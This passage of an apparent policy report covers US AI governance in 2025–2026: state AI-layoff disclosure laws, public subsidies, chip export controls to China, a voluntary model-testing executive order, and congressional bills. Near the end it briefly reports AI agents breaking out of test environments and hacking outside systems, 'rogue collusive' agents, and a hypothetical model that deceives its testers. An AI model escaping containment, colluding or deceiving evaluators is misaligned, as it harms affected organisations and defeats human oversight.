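All of them lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Sanders expects to chair the committee that received the Hawley and Warner bill. As chair, he could call hearings on AI and work whenever he likes. But he would need another chair's help with his superintelligence ban, the measure he now cares most about, because it went to a different committee.

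Concern about local costs has so far done more than concern about jobs to stop data-centre construction. Sanders's office counted more than 100 communities with data-centre moratoriums by March 2026. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that voters passed 46 of 47 local measures restricting data centres in November. But a data centre refused by one town usually goes to another, and voters worried about their electricity bills may lose interest once the company offers to cover those bills.

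### What the states have made employers disclose

The labour argument has produced state laws that build on an older rule requiring employers to give warning before a mass layoff. The laws add a question about whether AI is a cause.

New York changed its layoff notices in 2025 to require employers to disclose when AI is behind a layoff. A year later, no employer in the state had cited AI in a notice. Connecticut's law, signed in June 2026, requires the same disclosure and makes employers tell job applicants when they use AI in hiring. It took effect in October. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 951 in September. From July 2027, it will require employers to say when AI is behind a mass layoff, and the state will publish a summary every quarter. California's union federation sponsored the bill, and the federation's president called it and three related laws a first step towards "guardrails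 on AI at work".

New York's empty record is hard to reconcile with what employers say elsewhere. Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs, found that employers nationally blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 percent of all cuts. That was 2.6 times as many as in the same period of 2025. A company may sound efficient when it tells investors it is replacing staff with AI, but telling a labour department the same thing invites questions from unions. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, blames vague instructions. He says "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until the state explains what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

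A layoff also rarely has a single cause, and better instructions won't solve that problem. Suppose a company loses a big customer, dismisses 100 support staff and buys a chatbot to handle the remaining calls. Nobody can say how many of the 100 lost their jobs to AI. GovAI raises the same doubt about the federal bills. Layoff notices also miss the people Amodei was most worried about, since a law firm can stop hiring graduates without dismissing anyone. The Hawley and Warner bill would at least collect information on hiring.

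The labour argument has won plenty of attention and, in three states, a law. These laws offer early warning to people who mainly fear job loss, but they don't help people who fear loss of control. It is too early to judge how long the laws will last, because one has produced no data, another is two months old and the third hasn't started.

### If the forecast fails

Amodei warns about both jobs and loss of control, so a bad forecast about jobs could damage his credibility on loss of control. There are already signs that the jobs forecast may be wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued in an essay that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment, which Fortune (2026) described as in sharp tension with Amodei's warnings. Two months earlier, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) had reported that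 Amodei was already changing his account. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) found experts who expect AI to change people's tasks more than it causes mass unemployment.

The forecast, made in May 2025, has until May 2030 to come true, and the number of layoffs that employers attribute to AI is rising quickly. McCrory could be right about the present and Amodei about a few years from now. But Amodei gave the same range of one to five years in an essay in early 2026, without saying that this moved the deadline back. If he keeps doing this, listeners will stop treating it as a forecast.

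Advocates can reduce the risk by supporting measures that make sense whether or not forecasts of job losses prove right. Wyden's longer benefits would start only if unemployment rose, whatever the cause, so a wrong forecast would cost little. Representative Sara Jacobs, who co-sponsored the House version of the jobs-reporting bill, says nobody knows when or how far AI will change employment, and gives this as the reason to collect data. GovAI points out that officials could also err by preparing too little, because training schemes and tax credits take time to expand and might come too late if AI moved faster than earlier technologies.

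This caution makes it harder to use jobs to argue for larger demands. A senator who accepts that the effects are uncertain has good reason to support a survey, but little reason to support a halt to data centre construction.

The jobs argument can also be used to support the AI race it was meant to slow. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) includes endorsements of Kelly's bill from the Teamsters union and from Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under Biden. Raimondo said "We can't leave workers behind", and added that this was a condition of winning the global AI competition. A fund that pays for retraining may make faster automation easier for voters to accept. That is a reasonable goal if job loss is the main concern, but it doesn't help someone using jobs to argue for slowing down.

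### What the state has asked for in return

The industrial argument avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on a forecast of unemployment. AI companies want things that only governments can give, such as permits, federal land and public contracts. A government can attach conditions to each without passing a general law on AI, and companies that dislike the terms can decline. Supporters add that safety is good for business, since hospitals, banks and foreign ministries will pay for products they trust.

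The US government has attached many conditions to public support for technology, but few about the safety of AI models. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in grants for chip factories. Companies that took the money had to limit their expansion in China for ten years and pay construction workers the prevailing local wage. The Commerce Department also required companies asking for more than $150 million to plan for child care. None of the conditions covered the AI systems that the chips would train, although a government that can use chip grants to obtain child care could presumably use them to obtain other commitments, including on AI safety.

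Biden came closer in January 2025, in his last week in office, when he ordered agencies to offer federal sites for very large AI data centres. Companies using the sites would have to supply clean power and meet security standards, and the order called for evaluating the national-security risks of models developed there. Trump revoked the order that July, before anyone had built under it. His replacement order promised large data centres faster permits, federal land and financial support, but didn't call for any evaluation of the models.

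Trump signed that order on the day he launched his AI Action Plan, along with another that told agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The second order was aimed at what Trump called "woke AI", and it shows that governments can influence how companies build models by attaching conditions to public money. The Action Plan's condition on funding for states worked directly against regulation.

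According to the AI Now Institute, companies began asking the state for investment and subsidies, not only relief from regulation, during the Biden administration, in what the institute calls "AI arms race 2.0". The administration wanted to expand the industry quickly and attached only a few conditions to its support. OpenAI's lobbying included a similarly narrow list of conditions, among them renewable energy and compliance with security measures. Trump then dropped the Biden administration's conditions and increased the support. The institute warns that companies in this position become "too strategically important" to fail and can present any demand for accountability as a threat to the nation.

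AI Now's account fits what happened to Biden's conditions. It is less convincing as proof that public money bought nothing because of weak officials, since the government may have had little to bargain with. The $500 billion of private money promised for Stargate is almost 13 times the CHIPS grant budget, and AI Now reports that OpenAI threatened to move its business elsewhere if Washington didn't support it enough. Land, permits and grid connections probably give a government more leverage than cash does, at least in the United States. Public money might give governments more leverage in Europe, where private investment is smaller. The European Commission has announced €20 billion for computing centres that would each hold 100,000 AI chips.

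Industrial policy can also entrench the leading companies. AI Now cites legal research suggesting that Stargate could let a few American firms lock in their dominance. Some safety advocates could accept this, because a government can inspect three developers more easily than thirty, and fewer competitors might mean less pressure to rush. But it would also concentrate power, which is one of the dangers Amodei lists.

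Trust helps sell many products, but buyers mostly care about what they can see. A bank will check whether a model leaks customer data or gives wrong answers about loans. It cannot check whether the developer is losing control of a stronger model that nobody outside the company has used, and it has no reason to pay extra for that control. Customers may push companies towards reliability and still leave someone else to deal with the most dangerous systems.

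### A public stake in speed

A government that invests in AI also has something to lose if development slows. This problem also arises on the left, in a plan from Bernie Sanders. In June 2026 he proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, to be held in a public fund worth nearly $7 trillion (Cappelletti, 2026, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*). An independent commission would oversee the fund, and the returns would pay for health care, education, housing and direct payments to Americans.

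Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that owning shares in these companies would give the government a reason never to let them fail. If investors expected a long pause and the shares fell by a fifth, the fund would lose about $1.4 trillion, and millions of people would receive smaller payments and could blame whoever voted for the pause. Sanders asked for such a pause three months after proposing the fund. He evidently didn't feel the conflict, but a later senator whose constituents relied on the money might.

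One reply is that private shareholders want speed at least as much as a public owner would, and they don't answer to the people who would suffer from an accident. A public owner could accept lower profits. A government can also separate promoting an industry from regulating it. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics complained that promotion came first. In 1974 Congress voted to abolish it and give regulation to a new agency. The US government still combines the two roles for AI. CAISI, its AI testing body, belongs to the Commerce Department, which also awards the chip grants and promotes American AI abroad.

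## Chip export controls: the clearest success and its reversal

The Commerce Department both promotes American AI abroad and decides which chips American companies may sell to China. In October 2022 it cut China off from the most powerful ones. People worried about advanced AI helped design that policy, which is probably the most forceful measure they have helped get from a government. Three years later, a different president was allowing some of the chips to be sold to China in return for a share of the revenue.

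### From a think tank to the White House

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It counted the grant as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. Two more grants in 2021 brought the total to about $102 million. CSET's first director was Jason Matheny, who had run the research agency of the US intelligence services, and its early fellows included Ben Buchanan, who studied cyber operations.

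Open Philanthropy gave its reasons for funding CSET in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It thought security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which doesn't prevent accidents or arms races, and that "the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority could make such risks much worse". It hoped better advice would make officials more careful, but worried that CSET might draw the government's attention to AI too soon.

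Matheny also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018 with Eric Schmidt as chairman. The commission's 2021 report, which mentioned China 696 times, recommended tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. It also called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and work more closely with commercial developers, as Transformer notes.

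Several of these people joined the White House when Joe Biden took office. The Carnegie Endowment's *Implementing the Biden Administration’s China Strategy* (2026), a history that draws on interviews with officials, describes their roles. Matheny oversaw technology policy. Tarun Chhabra, also from CSET, ran the technology team at the National Security Council, and Chris McGuire, a former research director at the commission, joined him there. McGuire and Chhabra led the search for points in the chip supply chain where the United States could cut China off.

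The team settled on its approach by the summer of 2021 and had a plan for the first controls by the year's end. It worked in relative secrecy, so that China wouldn't learn how much was coming, and consulted leading AI companies informally. Departments then argued over the plan for most of 2022. That August, China staged a show of military force in response to a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House. One official told Carnegie that this reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger". The Commerce Department announced the controls on 7 October, weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

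By then Matheny had become president of RAND, the source of Amodei's entente strategy. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, and he spent it on training and research on technology policy.

### Why chips, and what the controls cover

AI developers need data, algorithms, researchers and computing power. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, and researchers can move abroad, but computing power depends on advanced chips that only a few factories can make. In 2020 Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington should stop worrying about data and concentrate on computing power. He had been persuaded by the "scaling laws", the finding that models improve predictably when trained with more computing power. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he credits a 2020 paper on these laws by Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic.

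The United States and its friends also controlled the supply. Nvidia designs its chips in California, a Taiwanese company makes them, and the factories depend on machines from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. CSET and the commission concluded that China would find it very hard to build such machines itself.

The 2022 rule required a licence to sell China chips above a certain level of performance, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, or the equipment to make such chips. It also covered chips made in foreign factories that used American technology.

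The rule only covered powerful chips that could also exchange data with each other very quickly. Nvidia soon slowed that connection, kept most of the computing power, and sold the result to China as the H800. In October 2023 the Commerce Department closed this gap by counting a chip's total performance and its performance per unit of chip area. Buchanan says he would use that measure from the start if he could do it again.

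The administration also changed its goal. The United States had been content to keep China about two generations behind in chips, but in September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible". The reasoning was that a buyer can link many old chips together. If an old chip does a quarter of the work of a new one, four of them will do the same job, so a government willing to pay for the extra chips and electricity can make up for being two generations behind.

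### How much came from worry about AI

The government's reasons were mainly military, and the Pentagon could have given all of them without help from a think tank. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) describes the chips as "used in military applications". The rule itself, the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), cites China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. It also mentions China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and describes AI's uses in military planning, radar and jamming.

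Chhabra has since said that the military justification was partly a matter of presentation. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he recalls that language models were "a big focus" in 2022, but that the chips' use in nuclear simulations was easiest for people to understand. He says the chips were used this way, but not on a scale that export controls would much affect. His interviewer guessed that about 1 or 2 percent of the chips went to such work. Carnegie's history supports his account, since Biden officials described the controls as essential to winning a race to AGI. Buchanan disagrees in part, saying that everything in the military justification was true and that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies".

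The officials plainly expected AI to become very powerful, but in these accounts they feared that China would have it and hardly mention anyone losing control of it. According to Carnegie, AI safety "only entered the discussion late in the administration". People from a centre whose main funder had warned against the single-minded pursuit of superiority went on to write a policy of keeping as large a lead as possible. The foundation's money helped to put well-prepared people into positions of influence, but its stated reasons for the funding are evidence against the idea that it was paying for chip controls.

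Rivalry with China would probably have produced some controls anyway. The first Trump administration had already acted against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei. The Pentagon feared that China's armed forces were catching up, and the State and Energy departments also supported limits. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that both parties in Congress cheered the controls and that Republicans wanted more. But the controls applied to a whole country, were based on computing power and were in place before ChatGPT, which is hard to explain unless some officials already believed in the scaling laws. Without them, Washington would likely have kept restricting individual companies and weapons laboratories, and gone further only once AI was front-page news.

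The evidence about who worked where and when is good, but the evidence about motives is weaker because most of it comes from people who are proud of the policy and would look far-sighted if it had been about language models from the start. Chhabra now runs national security policy at Anthropic, which lobbies for the controls. The claim that rivalry would have been enough to produce the controls is a counterfactual guess.

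It also helped that the president could act without Congress, where arguments about China may be less reliably persuasive than their reputation suggests. One White House official told Carnegie that, apart from the CHIPS Act, "the argument about China competition didn't tend to move people that much" in Congress.

### Selling chips to beat China

Some officials in the Biden administration had already argued for selling chips to China. Treasury officials, led by Janet Yellen, thought China would catch up whatever Washington did, and that cutting it off would push it to build its own industry. They preferred to keep China dependent on American technology, which would give the United States leverage in negotiations, including those over AI. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, leaned the same way, and Nvidia lobbied so hard that one official called its effort a "scorched-earth campaign". Biden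 sided with the National Security Council, which favoured restrictions, but under Trump the supporters of chip sales prevailed for a while.

| Date | What Washington did | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Required licences for the best AI chips and the tools to make them | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Extended the limits to slower chips made for the Chinese market | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Issued the "diffusion rule", a worldwide licensing system | Tighter |
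| April 2025 | Stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the rules | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule | Looser |
| July and August 2025 | Allowed sales of the H20 and a similar AMD chip, for 15 percent of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Allowed sales of the much stronger H200 to approved customers, for 25 percent | Looser |
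| November 2026 | Required licences to rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Tighter |

The diffusion rule was the most ambitious of these measures. It sorted countries into tiers and aimed to keep large groups of advanced chips in trusted places. A former official compared this approach to "a nonproliferation regime for supercomputers". The rule also restricted exports of some models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and are needed to copy it. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration dropped the rule before enforcing it.

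Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, then lobbied Trump in person over the H20. Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, calls the government's 15 percent fee unprecedented. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the plan was to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), the remark so angered Chinese officials that they told developers not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

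At a conference in September 2025, speakers used the race with China to defend both selling it chips and refusing to. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* reports that Sriram Krishnan of the White House proposed to measure success by market share, which favours selling. Amodei said that selling the chips was "mortgaging our future as a country". Neither questioned that America had to win, but they disagreed about what AI will become. If a few years of AI progress can settle which country dominates, every chip sold to China helps a rival during those years. If AI is more like aircraft or telephones, refusing to sell gives away customers and the income that pays for the next generation of chips. Calling AI a race with China doesn't help an official decide which forecast is right.

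Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls as well as a safety argument for them. Chhabra says the company doesn't want American hardware in Chinese data centres helping China reach the frontier or compete with American companies. He also answers Lutnick well by pointing out that Anthropic trains models on Amazon's chips and Google trains on its own. Both companies learned to do without Nvidia for ordinary business reasons, so a determined government could presumably do the same. Chhabra says China usually buys a product until local firms can make it, then pushes the foreign supplier out.

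### Renting what China could not buy

For years Chinese companies could legally rent restricted chips in other countries over the internet. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule limits this by requiring a licence for chips going into any data centre in the world that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 760 Nvidia H100s. Because buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand might pass advanced chips on, the rule also requires licences for sending them to those countries, with an exception for American companies' operations there.

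The rule's timing owed much to a scandal. Huang had resigned after revelations of affairs, including one with an alleged Chinese spy, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) reports that the scandal led both parties to scrutinize Nvidia and the Commerce Department's enforcement much more closely. The department had been working on the rule for some time, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that it could help answer the department's critics. In National Review, a conservative magazine, Stuttaford's *Nvidia* (2026) welcomed the rule as overdue.

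The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The Treasury had been the loudest opponent of strict controls in 2022. The announcement uses "super intelligence" for the chips and servers that earlier rules called advanced computing, so the new label is not evidence that officials have begun to fear superintelligence.

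In early December 2026, Washington was tightening the controls while still allowing chip sales. Morrison Foerster's summary lists no change to the policy on H200s. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) describes that policy as a case-by-case review of applications, with conditions on security and supply. The H200 is at least as powerful as the H100, which the Biden administration barred in 2022.

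### What the controls did to China's AI

Scott Alexander estimates that the United States has ten times China's computing power, which is one sign that the controls work. Phenomenal World compares the $320 billion that four American companies were spending in 2025 with an expected $98 billion for AI in China, a ratio of a little over three to one. If both ratios are about right, Chinese developers get much less computing power for their money, as one would expect if they can't buy the best chips. But the American spending figure covers more than AI, so the comparison is rough.

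The controls have done less to hold back Chinese models, which were within a few percentage points of American ones on tests by 2025. Phenomenal World argues that DeepSeek's success shows the ban was either pointless, if the company did without American chips, or a failure, if it smuggled them. A committee of the House of Representatives concluded that DeepSeek had bought restricted chips through Singapore. But DeepSeek has said it trained its breakthrough model on H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 limits and could sell legally until October 2023. That makes its success better evidence of a badly drawn rule than of what Chinese developers can do under a strict one.

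Smuggling is a serious problem. In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of Nvidia's systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is around a million chips. Buchanan accepts that the enforcement office has too little money, but he thinks the government could enforce the controls.

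Chinese companies are also making more chips of their own. Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, an opinion piece, points to Huawei, which earned $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025 and expected $12 billion in 2026. The controls guaranteed Huawei customers who couldn't buy elsewhere. Gaps in the controls also helped it. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Chhabra and Buchanan, notes that China's imports of chip-making equipment doubled after the controls began, partly because Washington would restrict sales to one factory but not to another across the street. Buchanan says a blanket ban on the equipment was an option, and he wishes the administration had done more and acted sooner.

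People who think the controls gained time and people who think they spurred Chinese self-reliance can both be right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that controls hold China to a tenth of American computing power until 2030, when its own chips catch up. Without controls, it would have half of American computing power throughout, but would depend on American chips until 2035. If the most dangerous AI arrives in 2028, the controls have kept China far behind. If it arrives in 2032, China has caught up and the United States can no longer cut off its supply of chips, whereas without controls it still could.

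Chhabra said in September 2025 that he expected transformative AI within three years, so in his view little beyond the early years matters. He also denies that China would have stayed dependent on American chips for long. China's refusal to buy the H20 supports him, since it could have kept relying on American chips and chose not to. But by then Beijing had learned from three years of controls that Washington could cut off supplies at any time, so nobody can say what it would have done in 2022.

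### What they did to talks

The controls hurt relations with China but didn't end diplomacy. Most contact had already stopped after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Carnegie lists the controls, that visit and Russia's invasion of Ukraine as the main causes of the crisis that followed, and says the crisis made the White House more eager for a summit. Biden met Xi Jinping in Bali five weeks after the controls came out, and they agreed to open a channel between senior advisers. Disputes over the controls, arms sales to Taiwan and a stray Chinese balloon delayed the channel until the spring of 2023. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that AI would never control decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

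That agreement is narrow, and the talks might have gone further without the controls. China also retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which American manufacturers need, and announced much wider limits in October 2025. Each government can now damage the other's industry, which gives both a reason to negotiate but fills the agenda with trade.

Mark Beall, who wants an agreement with China on runaway AI, sees the controls as American leverage. When Trump eased them in December 2025, soon after meeting Xi in South Korea, he announced two conditions, that the chips go only to approved customers and that the United States receive a quarter of the proceeds. The November 2026 tightening came as Trump was preparing for more talks with Xi, and he could in principle offer to relax it in exchange for a concession on AI risk.

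### Did the controls address the risk, and did they last?

The controls won attention in both parties and became binding rules that took a great deal of business from a very powerful company, so they easily pass the first two tests. Whether they addressed the right risk depends on which risk one worries about. If the worry is that an authoritarian government will get powerful AI first, the controls address it directly, though imperfectly.

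For someone who fears loss of control over AI, export controls only help if the United States does something useful with its lead. Buchanan similarly says that a lead in computing power provides time, and "if we don't use that time, we get zero points". But he wants to use it to win foreign markets and get AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The Biden administration set up a testing body and asked the largest developers to report on their models, but it didn't make any of them slow down, and American companies spent those years building stronger systems as fast as they could.

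The controls may also help reduce the risk of losing control of AI, though few people planned this. To obey the November rule, data centres must know which customers are using large amounts of computing power and where those customers have their headquarters. Nvidia says it will require companies that rent out its chips to verify who and where their users are. Inspectors would need much the same information to enforce a treaty on superintelligence. The rule currently applies only to customers with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, so it would not reveal a dangerous project at an American company.

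The record on the last test is mixed. The basic restriction has survived for four years and a change of party, much longer than Biden's order on AI, but the goal of the largest possible lead has not. The November rule also formally repealed the controls on model weights, the part of the diffusion rule that dealt with AI models themselves. Within about a year and a half, one chief executive's lobbying helped loosen the controls and a scandal around him helped tighten them. Advocates who want to use a lead to work on safety need to know that it will last another two years, and this history gives them little assurance. The Commerce Department is taking comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster has suggested that the industry use them to question the limit on rented computing power.

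## Model testing and new bills in Washington in 2026

Export controls leave American companies free to build and release what they like at home. Washington considered limiting that freedom twice in 2026. In the spring, the concern was hacking, which officials treated as a matter of national security. In September, researchers at the AI companies warned of human extinction. Both episodes happened under the same president and Congress, so they allow a better comparison of the two ways of arguing than most cases do, though an imperfect one.

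### Mythos and the draft order

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at hacking than earlier models, but did not release it for general sale. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company feared hackers could use the model to attack critical infrastructure. Anthropic gave it to the US government and to a few technology and financial companies whose software much of the internet relies on.

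Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the administration's attitude changed sharply after that announcement. For months officials had dismissed national-security risks from AI and had dealt with AI mainly by trying to override state laws. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, then took charge of a response.

Officials soon disagreed about who should test such models. The Commerce Department already had agreements with the leading developers that let CAISI, its testing body, examine models before release. But Kahn notes that CAISI's experts don't necessarily have access to classified information, and the intelligence agencies wanted to do the testing. Kevin Hassett, the National Economic Council's director, suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media.

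Weeks of negotiation produced a draft order much milder than drug licensing. The voluntary scheme, described in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, would let the government study a model for 90 days before its public release. The National Security Agency (NSA) would run classified tests, and the Treasury would help AI companies share their findings with defenders of critical infrastructure. In earlier tests, companies had mostly told officials what they expected a model to do. A former official who had seen the draft told CyberScoop that agencies now felt ready to test models themselves.

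Anthropic and OpenAI both indicated support. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other Trump loyalists wanted the president to go further and make testing compulsory.

### The calls of 21 May

The White House invited the heads of five companies to watch Trump sign the order on the afternoon of 21 May. It cancelled the signing about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Trump told reporters that he didn't like parts of the order, that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody", and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

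David Sacks, who had left his post as the White House's AI adviser in March, had telephoned Trump that morning. Earlier in the week Sacks had attended briefings on the order and reportedly said he would not oppose it. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies both build advanced models, also called the president. According to Kahn, who draws on Politico's reporting, Sacks objected that voluntary review would work like a licence in practice and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Frazier and Rozenshtein add that he warned of handing China the lead. One of their sources explained the decision by saying that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted".

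Trump publicly gave China as his reason, but it is hard to know how much it influenced him. He might have disliked the order just as much if China had no AI industry, and two of the callers had products to release. Competition with China was also an odd objection to this order, since the tests were supposed to guard against foreign hackers, among others. Both sides made national-security arguments, and Trump sided with the one that reached him last.

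The former official who spoke to CyberScoop thought the administration had trapped itself with its language. It had come into office promising no guardrails on AI, and it had no better word than "guardrails" for testing models to make sure they don't disrupt security.

### What Trump signed on 2 June

Trump signed an order twelve days later, this time without a ceremony (Fortune, 2026). According to a note in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026), the text is nearly identical to the draft leaked in May. The important change was the cut in the review period from 90 days to 30.

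Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* cites a source who credits Sacks with the shorter period and with keeping the scheme voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. The source also says that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, pushed for a clause stating that the order authorises no mandatory licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein had already quoted that clause from the May draft, so the order Sacks stopped already ruled out the licensing he feared, and the clause can't have resulted from the postponement.

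The cut from 90 days to 30 did address a practical objection. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who noted that companies had released six models in a recent three-month stretch. At that pace, the government would be reviewing about six models at any time with a 90-day period, and about two with a 30-day one. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI had the staff to review six at once.

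The cut from 90 days to 30 is also smaller than it looks, because the two periods end at different points. The signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives officials up to 30 days before a company shares a model with "other trusted partners", such as the operators of critical infrastructure. CyberScoop reports that the draft's 90 days ran until public release. If a company let its partners use a model for two months before selling it to everyone, officials would still have about three months' notice before public release.

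Most of the order concerns the government's own defences. It directs agencies to secure their networks, hire more cybersecurity specialists, and offer better tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their "advanced cyber capabilities". The order does not mention loss of control, and it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but routinely deceived its testers.

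Agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary scheme and seem to have nearly met the deadline. Goryachev (2026) writes in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* that the White House went over a finished version with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August.

Meanwhile the White House was exercising more power than the order gave it. Kahn reports that it had stopped Anthropic from offering Mythos to more companies, citing national security. Frazier and Rozenshtein quote Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who calls this kind of back-channel control "opaque and essentially lawless". Such control may have done more than the order to keep dangerous models off the market, but it depended on who was in the White House and what they thought of the company.

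### The warnings of September

Congress was working on AI risk well before September. In June Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, circulated a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden many state laws. ArcaMax quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praising the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposing its override of state laws. Bullock thought it was the best federal plan for frontier AI so far, but that it would still make things worse unless Congress narrowed the override.

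Two bills followed on 23 July. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire independent auditors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes a sentence in which Obernolte promised that the bill would both protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the United States "the global leader in AI". The other, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Ted Lieu's office's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

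Committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By then, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems.

Jacob Coxon then resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reports this and a personal estimate from Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on keeping AI systems to their intended aims. Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he judged current models low-risk.

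Nobody had recast these warnings in national-security, industrial or labour terms, and some politicians repeated them unchanged. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, wrote that he had been hearing for years about "the existential threat to humankind", and that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). He also mentioned the economy and national security.

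Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal cited the incidents when they asked Senate leaders for a vote on a bill they had introduced a year earlier. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their letter, in which they said that swarms of agents hacking public websites had removed any doubt that AI could "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure". The bill would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for several dangers, including loss of control, but the senators gave hacking as the reason for the tests.

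On 16 September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to the Senate. It cited the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers, and described the risks as "catastrophic and plausibly existential". In the next paragraph it appealed to national security and "the future of American communities". It asked for standards that the government would set and enforce. The signatories were a much wider group than usually writes to senators about extinction, ranging from the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm to Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies.

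The leaders who controlled the legislative calendar were unmoved. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that the companies could regulate themselves and that under a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China". Trump called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, saw nothing that would get a vote, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The House then recessed for six weeks, until after the elections.

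### The White House accord

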